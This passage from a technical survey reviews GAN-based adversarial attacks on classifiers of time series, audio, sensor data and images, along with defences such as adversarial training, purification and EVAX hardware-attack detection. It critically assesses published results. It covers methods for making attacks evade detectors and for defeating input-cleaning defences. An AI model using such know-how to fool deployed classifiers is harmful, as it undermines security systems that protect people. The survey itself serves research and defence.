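Baronov and colleagues suggest adding a discriminator to make GENADA's attacks less conspicuous. Sokerin and colleagues had already used one for that purpose, but in a per-input attack without a generator. Their discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that someone has altered a series. It trains first, and its weights then stay fixed while the attack runs. Each step of iterative FGSM follows the gradient of

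$$J(f(x'), y) - \alpha \log D(x'),$$

where $J$ is the target model's loss. The attack therefore tries to raise the model's error and lower the discriminator's suspicion at the same time. A variant combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which avoids having to choose the weight $\alpha$.

A discriminator trained only on strong attacks would miss weak ones. Sokerin and colleagues begin with strong perturbations that are easy to detect. As long as the discriminator is more than 90% accurate, they weaken the attack by a fifth, make new examples and continue training. After eight rounds, the attack has about 17% of its initial strength.

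They ran the attack on six datasets and four types of network. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1. "Effect" is 1 minus the target model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. "Concealment" is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score.

| Attack | Effect | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| With discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
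| With discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

On these figures, the attack is much harder to detect and does only slightly less damage. But the discriminator used to measure concealment also guided the attack. The attacker used the discriminator's gradients to search for inputs it would miss, while SGM had no access to it. A defender would use a different detector, perhaps one trained on concealed attacks, and the table doesn't show whether the attack would evade that detector.

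Choosing the best settings explains less of the gain. Sokerin and colleagues report the best result over a grid of settings, and the weighted sum had an extra parameter to tune, but the harmonic version did about as well without that parameter.

Their version of iterative FGSM also has no limit on the total perturbation. It moves each point by up to 0.05 per step and typically ran for at least 40 steps, so in principle a point could move by 2. The discriminator is therefore the main thing keeping the series realistic. Sokerin and colleagues show plots in which the concealed attacks leave fewer artefacts, but they did not test whether people could spot the attacks.

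The method failed when combined with SimBA, an attack that needs only queries to the target model. SimBA picks points at random, slightly raises or lowers them, and keeps a change if it lowers the model's confidence. The discriminator could not find a consistent pattern in these changes, so it provided little guidance. The concealment results therefore apply to attackers who can compute gradients through the target model.

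### Generators for sound

The need for speed is clearer in audio, because an attacker may have to act while someone is talking. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator for recordings. The generator uses Wave-U-Net, a network that was originally designed to separate sound sources and handles clips of different lengths. It trains through the target model without a discriminator, using a classification loss and a penalty on the perturbation's $L_2$ norm.

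The generator can target many classes because it learns a grid of numbers for each one, as CAG does for images, and adds the grid for the chosen class at its narrowest layer. For a system that recognises 109 speakers, the generator takes up 3.53 MB, compared with 259 MB for separate generators.

The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks and the time each took per clip.

| Task | Clip length | Generator | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
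|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 1 s | 97.77% in 0.05 s | 96.03% in 1.36 s | 97.92% in 9.16 s |
| Speaker recognition | 1.75 s | 98.35% in 0.05 s | 97.47% in 4.33 s | 98.08% in 10.74 s |
| Everyday sounds | About 3 s | 92.93% in 0.05 s | 91.74% in 1.85 s | 92.55% in 4.69 s |

FGSM was as fast as the generator but succeeded on less than 15% of clips. The generator succeeded as often as the slow attacks and ran as fast as FGSM, which is a better result than GENADA's against iterative FGSM. Audio clips contain tens of thousands of values, so a generator has many more places to make small changes than in a series of 150 points.

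#### Attacking speech as it happens

The generator needs the whole clip before it can start, so even a fast generator is too late to attack live speech. Xie and colleagues therefore made universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare in advance. They kept the trained generator fixed, replaced its input recording with a list of numbers, and adjusted the numbers until the output worked on most clips. These perturbations made the classifiers output the attacker's chosen class for 89.90% of commands, 89.59% of speaker clips and 86.05% of everyday sounds.

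When Xie and colleagues trained their attack on a surrogate model and used it against a different one, the target misclassified 73.48%, 80.50% and 69.26% of clips. They call this a fooling rate, but it includes clips the target would have misclassified without an attack, when its error rates were about 11%, 7% and 17%. The figures also count any wrong answer, so they don't show how often a transferred attack produced the label the attacker wanted.

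All these tests added the perturbation to a digital recording. To attack a smart speaker, the perturbation would have to still work after being played through a loudspeaker, crossing a room and being picked up by a microphone. It would also have to work when it starts earlier or later than the target audio, whereas in training the two always began together.

Xie and colleagues did not report a listening test either. The perturbation's peak was about 3% of the recording's peak for commands and speakers, and about 13% for everyday sounds. Comparing peaks is a poor way to judge how audible the perturbation is in the quiet parts of a clip, such as pauses between words. Faint noise is easiest to hear there, much as it is easier to see on a smooth stretch of a curve.

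### Wearable sensors: a backdoor in name only

Motion-sensor readings from phones and watches can reveal what a person is doing or who is carrying the device. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes a generator that alters these readings before the device sends them to a cloud service for classification.

Chathoth and Lee call the altered readings "poisoned" and the perturbation a "backdoor trigger", but theirs is an evasion attack under the usual definitions, given in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020). A poisoning attack interferes with training, while an evasion attack makes a finished model err on new inputs. Chathoth and Lee trained their classifiers on clean data and never changed them. They report that activation clustering, a defence that looks for backdoors, failed to separate attacked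 readings from clean ones. Because no one had planted a backdoor in the classifier, this result is weak evidence of how well the method detects real ones.

Chathoth and Lee's generator is an autoencoder without a discriminator. It minimises the classification loss for the attacker's chosen label plus a penalty on the perturbation's squared $L_2$ norm. They say the attacker sees only the classifier's predictions. But like Duan and colleagues, who attacked face classifiers, they don't explain how to get the training gradients from predictions alone, so their attack may be semi-white-box.

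The tests covered one system that checks whether two recordings of walking come from the same person and two that recognise activities such as sitting or climbing stairs. In the main tests, the generator learned from 70% of the classifier's own training data. In another set of tests, it learned from separate data, which made up 70% of the whole dataset in the results shown here.

| Data | Success, shared data | Average change | Success, separate data | Average change |
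|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 91% | 0.22 | 81% | 0.39 |
| MotionSense | 98% | 0.08 | 98% | 0.53 |
| UCI | 97% | 0.09 | 98% | 0.56 |

Chathoth and Lee describe the changes as minimal in both cases. With separate data, though, the changes to the activity readings were about six times as large, and slightly larger than the random noise they used for comparison. The generator had still learned something, since the noise succeeded on only 20% of MotionSense samples, but changes that large may be noticeable.

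In the separate-data tests, the attack's success rate on the gait data fell from 81% to 54% when the generator's share of the data was cut from 70% to 10% and the classifier's was raised from 10% to 70%. The remaining 20% was used for testing. The generator had less to learn from, but the classifier may also have been harder to fool because it had more training data.

These tests compared the attack only with random noise, fixed shifts and zeroed readings. They did not include FGSM or PGD, so they don't show whether the generator attacks better than a per-input search. The loss also has no term that keeps the accelerometer and gyroscope readings physically consistent with each other or the curves smooth.

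It is also unknown whether such a generator would work on a different person's device. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested how well per-input attacks transfer between models, people, sensor positions on the body and datasets. Untargeted attacks usually transferred well, but targeted ones succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, and transfer fell sharply as the two systems' data became less alike. Making a gait system accept a stranger is a targeted attack, so a generator trained on one group of users with phones in their pockets might fail on people who wear the sensor on their wrist.

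## Defended models, stronger baselines and defensive uses

Most of the target models described so far had ordinary training, which did nothing to prepare them for altered inputs. In adversarial training, the best-established defence, a model learns to classify attacked inputs correctly. Each round searches for perturbations that raise the loss $J$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower it again:

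$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The inner search is an attack, usually PGD. A generator can attack the finished model, or replace PGD during training and produce the perturbations faster.

### AdvGAN against hardened networks

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training. The first used FGSM examples, the second, ensemble training, added FGSM examples made against two other networks, and the third used an iterative attack. The table gives AdvGAN's success rate, followed in brackets by the higher of the rates for FGSM and an optimisation attack.

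| Network | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 8.0% (4.6%) | 6.3% (4.2%) | 5.6% (4.4%) |
| B (MNIST) | 7.2% (6.0%) | 5.8% (3.2%) | 6.6% (9.0%) |
| C (MNIST) | 18.7% (3.0%) | 13.5% (2.2%) | 12.6% (1.9%) |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 16.0% (13.1%) | 14.3% (10.3%) | 29.5% (22.8%) |
| Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | 14.3% (7.6%) | 13.9% (8.4%) | 20.8% (14.9%) |

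AdvGAN did better than both alternatives in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Adversarial training still stopped most of its attacks, which had succeeded on 94.7% to 99.3% of inputs when the same networks had no defence.

Xiao and colleagues built all these attacks against the undefended networks, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model. The results show how often these attacks still succeed after the owner hardens the model, but not how well AdvGAN would do if it trained against the hardened model.

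The CIFAR-10 success rates may also include mistakes that the attacks didn't cause. All three attacks did best against the networks with iterative training, which is normally the strongest of the three defences. Baytaş and Deb (2021) point out in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* that training on strong attacks lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. If the success rates count every wrong answer, they include the errors these networks would make without an attack. AdvGAN's lead of 6 to 7 points over its better rival on these two networks is a safer guide to its strength.

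In a second test, the attacker couldn't see the undefended network's weights either and had to train a surrogate. AdvGAN succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of digits against the hardened versions of network B, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% when the attacker had those weights, even though the attacker now had less information. One possible explanation is that the surrogate kept changing while the generator trained, so the generator couldn't rely on features specific to one network. On CIFAR-10, the black-box rates were slightly lower than the rates with the weights. FGSM and the optimisation attack reached only 2.4% to 3.5% on MNIST, but their examples had to transfer from network A, while AdvGAN could query network B.

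### The MNIST challenge

*MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited researchers to attack a digit classifier hardened against an iterative attack. Each entry was an altered copy of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The score was the classifier's accuracy on the altered digits, so a lower score meant a stronger attack. AdvGAN's two results were 92.76% and 88.93%, so the classifier got 7.24% and 11.07% of the digits wrong.

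The challenge network would have misclassified some of these digits without any attack. The challenge page doesn't give its accuracy on unaltered digits, but the weakest attack listed there reduced accuracy to 97.79%, and a similarly hardened network in Song and colleagues' experiments scored 98.4% on unaltered digits. If the challenge network also scored 98.4%, AdvGAN caused errors on about 5.6% of the digits in the first case and 9.5% in the second.

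The two results come from different networks. AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 92.76% on a network whose weights the organisers kept secret. Participants could see its predictions only by emailing a complete entry, so AdvGAN presumably relied on transfer. The 88.93% figure is for a public network. The organisers released the secret weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. The table compares the white-box results that Xiao and colleagues reported for the public network with those for the formerly secret one.

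| Attack | Public network | Released network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| PGD | 93.66% | 92.52% |
| Optimisation | 91.69% | |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | |
| PGD, 50 restarts | | 89.62% |
| Best later entry (August 2021) | | 88.00% |

AdvGAN is still first on the black-box leaderboard, which closed less than three weeks after AdvGAN was entered. The leaderboard has eight entries, four of which the organisers added as reference points. Transfer attacks have improved much since then, so the ranking shows only that AdvGAN was the best entry in autumn 2017. The result was strong for its time. AdvGAN reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76% without the secret weights, close to the 92.52% that a single run of 100-step PGD reached with them.

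The white-box result has held up less well. PGD starts from a random point, so an attacker can run it many times and count a digit as fooled if any run succeeds. On the released network, 50 runs lowered the accuracy from 92.52% to 89.62%. Xiao and colleagues don't mention repeated runs for their PGD baseline. Much of AdvGAN's 4.7-point lead may therefore come from giving PGD only one attempt. Between May 2018 and August 2021, twelve further entries lowered the accuracy to between 88.85% and 88.00%. AdvGAN's 88.93% is for a different network, so it can't be ranked among them, but it would no longer stand out.

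### Why a generator can fall short

A generator's single set of weights, $\phi$, has to replace a separate search for every input. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write down the loss that a generator and a per-input search can each reach. Comparing the two gives

$$\max_\phi \sum_i J\big(\theta,\, x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

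A generator can't produce a higher total loss than a separate search for each image, because the search can also choose any perturbation the generator outputs. Suppose a generator is too small to distinguish three images and has to use the same pattern on all of them. One pattern produces losses of 4, 1 and 3, and another produces 1, 5 and 2. Each pattern gives a total loss of 8, while a separate search for each image gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

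The inequality assumes a perfect search, though, and PGD often stops short of the best perturbation. A generator trained on thousands of images may learn patterns that a short search misses, which could explain why AdvGAN beat PGD on the public MNIST network.

Generators also have two weaknesses that the inequality leaves out. First, they may do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Chathoth and Lee's attack on gait recognition, for example, became much weaker when its generator had less training data. Second, a generator learns to attack the target model as it was during the generator's training. Baluja and Fischer's attack mostly failed against a network that differed from its target only in its starting weights. A white-box per-input attack avoids this second problem because it computes new gradients from the current model.

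AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks, can be a stronger baseline than PGD with many restarts. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a test of a hardened network with 50-step PGD and 1,000 restarts. Accuracy levelled off as the restarts increased and stayed above the accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. A generator that beats one run of PGD may therefore still be much weaker than the best known attack. Xiao and colleagues couldn't compare AdvGAN with AutoAttack, which came later, but Baronov and colleagues were still comparing GENADA with ten-step iterative FGSM in 2026.

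### When training pays for itself

The earlier break-even estimates assumed an hour of training, but counting gradient computations through the target model avoids that assumption. Han and colleagues trained each of their single-target ImageNet generators on 3.84 million images, counting repeats, with about one gradient computation per image. The table shows how many inputs such a generator would have to attack to save as many gradient computations as its training used.

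| Per-input attack | Gradients per input | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 3.84 million |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 384,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 5,000 | 768 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 1,000 restarts | 50,000 | 77 |

These estimates favour the generator because they leave out the computation needed to run and update it. They also assume that PGD uses all its restarts on every input, although it can stop as soon as one run succeeds. The last two rows compare attacks of different strength. An attacker who needs the success rate of 1,000 restarts saves no computation by switching to a generator that can't reach it.

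The numbers are smaller for time series. Baronov and colleagues trained GENADA for up to 200 passes through the data. The single-step version needs one gradient per series on each pass, while iterative FGSM needs ten per series it attacks. With the full 200 passes, training the generator takes as many gradients as using iterative FGSM to attack 20 times the number of training series. For GunPoint, which has 50 training series, that is 1,000 attacks.

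An attacker has to train a new generator whenever the target changes enough to make the old one useless. If a defender retrained an ImageNet classifier every week, an attacker using one of these generators would have to attack 384,000 photographs a week to use less computation than ten-step PGD. Starting each training run from the old generator's weights might reduce that number.

### Cleaning and detecting altered inputs

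A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before classification, which is called purification. Defense-GAN, which Baytaş and Deb describe, uses a GAN to reconstruct each input without the adversarial noise and then classifies the reconstruction. They note that the evidence covers FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so its effect on multi-step attacks is unclear.

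In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), a model classifies celebrity faces as female or male after a cleaning step replaces each photograph with a similar picture that a GAN can generate. The paper shows how misleading a test can be if the attacker ignores the cleaning step. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | No defence | Cleaning | Cleaning and adversarial training |
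|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |
| Attack designed to survive cleaning | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The last attack searches the GAN's own pictures for pairs of similar faces that the classifier labels differently. Cleaning can't fix these pictures because the GAN can already generate them exactly. Adversarial training on such pairs restored most of the accuracy. But in one check, the hardened classifier still gave inconsistent answers for 18% of the valid images that the attack had found against the original classifier.

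An attacker could similarly put the cleaning step between the generator and the target model during training, so that only perturbations that survive cleaning lower the loss. Some perturbations survive without this training, as most of Merrigan and Smeaton's did when the faces were blurred. Xiao and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated most defences that process the input before it reaches the model.

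Detectors have the same weakness, since an attacker can train a generator to fool both the detector and the classifier. AdvGAN already does something like this, with its discriminator as the detector. Detection should be easier if the generator has collapsed to one pattern, because the detector only has to recognise that pattern.

Recent research gives little evidence on adaptive attackers. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 289 publications on GAN-based defences, from January 2021 to June 2026. Of the 200 publications on detection, 179 considered only a general threat or didn't specify one. Among the 231 with original experiments, 13.4% included an explicit ablation and 6.9% repeated their runs. None of the 289 showed a defence working over a sustained period in real operation.

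According to the review, a claim of hardening should also state who the attacker is, what they know and how much they may change the input, and report accuracy on unaltered inputs. Preferably, it should include a test against an attack that adapts to the defence or that the model has not seen before.

### Training on generated attacks

Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN could speed up adversarial training but didn't test this. Wang and Yu trained a generator and a classifier together from scratch. The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier is trained on the original and altered images, weighted equally. The classifier replaces the discriminator, so no network checks whether the altered images look real.

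In their experiments, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could then appear to have settled even though a few more steps would have made the generator stronger. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps for each classifier update, or 25 on MNIST. On MNIST, the generator thus needed more steps than the PGD attack it replaced, which used ten in their training.

Wang and Yu report that their classifiers resist black-box attacks about as well as classifiers trained with PGD. Baytaş and Deb judge that the method doesn't improve on PGD training under attack but keeps much higher accuracy on unaltered images. The inequality above suggests why. Training against a generator lowers the loss that the generator can reach, but a per-input search may still find perturbations that the generator can't produce.

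More varied perturbations might close part of this gap. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses a generator to learn a distribution of perturbations around each input. According to Baytaş and Deb, the resulting classifiers perform worse than the best available ones but resist different attacks more evenly.

Baytaş and Deb's own generator receives only random numbers, not the image. It learns to make perturbations that move the classifier's features for a batch of altered images as far as possible from its features for the originals. They measure the gap between the two sets with the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The classifier learns to keep this distance small while still labelling the images correctly.

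Baytaş and Deb report robustness comparable to that of gradient-based training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with better accuracy on unaltered images. The generator may not be the main reason for these results. They argue that the classifier's distance term is crucial, and that training on strong generated attacks with only the usual classification loss is not enough. The same term might also improve PGD training.

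### Does hardening against one attack stop others?

Training a classifier against one kind of attack often doesn't protect it against another. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares ordinary PGD with a version that searches the input space of a generative model, so the altered image is still one the model can produce. A classifier trained on the generative attack kept only 3.21% accuracy under ordinary PGD, and one trained on PGD kept 15.53% under the generative attack. Training on both worked well on MNIST, with 96.03% accuracy under the generative attack and 95.70% under PGD, but MNIST is an easy dataset.

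Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, had more success. For each image, they searched the inputs of a ready-made GAN rather than training a generator to produce attacks. The GAN, StyleGAN, controls an image at several levels, from the camera's viewpoint to fine surface texture. They trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, using different attacks in training. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under five attacks. The spatial attack distorts the image's geometry, and the perceptual attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity.

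| Trained on | No attack | StyleGAN | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial attack | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

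Training on the StyleGAN attack gave an average accuracy of 42.1% under the four other attacks, compared with 13.0% for PGD training. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.9% to 89.5%. But the classifier still got more than 60% of images wrong under PGD, where PGD training did 17 points better. Training on the perceptual attack generalized almost as well, averaging 36.8%, but left accuracy on unaltered images much lower. Variety in the training attacks may therefore matter more than whether a GAN produced them.

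That could also explain the difference between 39.4% here and 3.21% in the earlier comparison. Poursaeed and colleagues changed coarse and fine features in separate groups, so some of their examples may have resembled small pixel perturbations. The two studies also used different images and may have used PGD at different strengths.

Training on generated images can make a classifier worse if their labels are unreliable. Poursaeed and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on images from Song and colleagues' noise search. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.5% to 98.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the search reduces image quality. Wrong labels could also contribute to the drop, since human raters had rejected more than a tenth of Song and colleagues' MNIST images. For Poursaeed and colleagues' own images of scenes and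 objects, the majority vote of three raters matched the intended label 99.2% of the time.

### Fake requests to phones

In mobile crowdsensing, a platform sends small tasks to people's phones, such as measuring noise in a street. An attacker can submit fake tasks that drain batteries and overload the system. In *Generative Adversarial Network-Driven Detection of Adversarial Tasks in Mobile Crowdsensing*, Chen and Kantarci (2022) generated 2,000 fake tasks with a GAN and tried to block them with the same GAN's discriminator. Tasks that passed the discriminator went on to an ordinary classifier.

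| Classifier | GAN tasks detected without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 97.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0% | 97.5% |
| Decision tree | 45.9% | 100% |

The discriminator also rejected 16.6% of legitimate tasks, which would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. Given 100 tasks from the GAN and 9,900 legitimate ones, it would block about 98 of the fake tasks and 1,640 of the legitimate ones.

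The defender also has an unrealistic advantage, because a real attacker would keep the discriminator private. Chen and Kantarci didn't test tasks generated by another GAN or let the attacker respond to the new filter. A discriminator that catches 97.5% of its own generator's output also suggests that the generator had not learned to imitate its training data well. In an ideally trained GAN, the discriminator would do no better than chance.

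It is also unclear whether the generated tasks would do any harm. The GAN trained on simulated tasks, 87% of them legitimate, and its loss doesn't reward draining batteries. Two classifiers accepted all the generated tasks, possibly because the tasks closely resembled legitimate ones.

### EVAX and hardware attacks

*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) used a GAN to train a detector for attacks on processors. Two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, exploit instructions that a processor runs early and later cancels, which can leave traces of secret data. Keeping defences on all the time slows the processor, so EVAX turns them on only when its detector raises an alarm.

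The detector reads 145 performance counters, which record events such as cancelled instructions. EVAX's generator takes random noise and an attack type and produces a set of counter values. The discriminator learns to tell whether a set comes from a real attack of that type. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues then train the detector, which is separate from the discriminator, on real and generated samples. They warn against Chen and Kantarci's approach of using the discriminator as the detector, because telling real samples from generated ones is a different task from telling attacks from harmless programs.

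A generated sample is a list of counter values, not a program, so nobody can run it to see whether it leaks data. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues instead check whether the same counters rise together as in real attacks of that type.

EVAX outperformed an earlier detector, PerSpectron, on 1.2 million samples from tools that automatically create new variants of hardware attacks. Neither detector had trained on samples from these tools. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.797 for PerSpectron and 0.985 for EVAX. EVAX also reads 39 more counters than PerSpectron, including 12 designed with the help of the generator, so the generated training data can't explain the whole improvement. In a separate test, EVAX's training raised the accuracy of a 16-layer network from 0.57–0.90 to 0.95–0.99, which is better evidence that the generated samples help.

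In simulation, the slowdown from one Spectre defence fell from 74% to 3.46% when the defence was turned on only after an alarm. However, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues report about four false alarms per million instructions, and the defence stays on for a million instructions after each alarm. If the false alarms were evenly spread, the defence would hardly ever turn off. The low slowdown fits better with the much lower false-alarm rate they report when the detector samples more often.

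The EVAX paper tested protection against unfamiliar attacks by removing one attack at a time from the training data. EVAX still detected 97% of samples from FlushConflict and 98% from Medusa, compared with 63% and 38% for PerSpectron. Three other attacks, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before EVAX detected them. After training on samples of these three, EVAX detected at least 99% of each.

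The EVAX threat model assumes an attacker who has a similar detector and can use it to design evasive attacks. But the automatic tools search for new ways to attack processors, not for ways to evade EVAX, and the researchers used manual techniques to make 400,000 samples designed to evade PerSpectron. Tuning a working program to evade EVAX itself would be a harder test.
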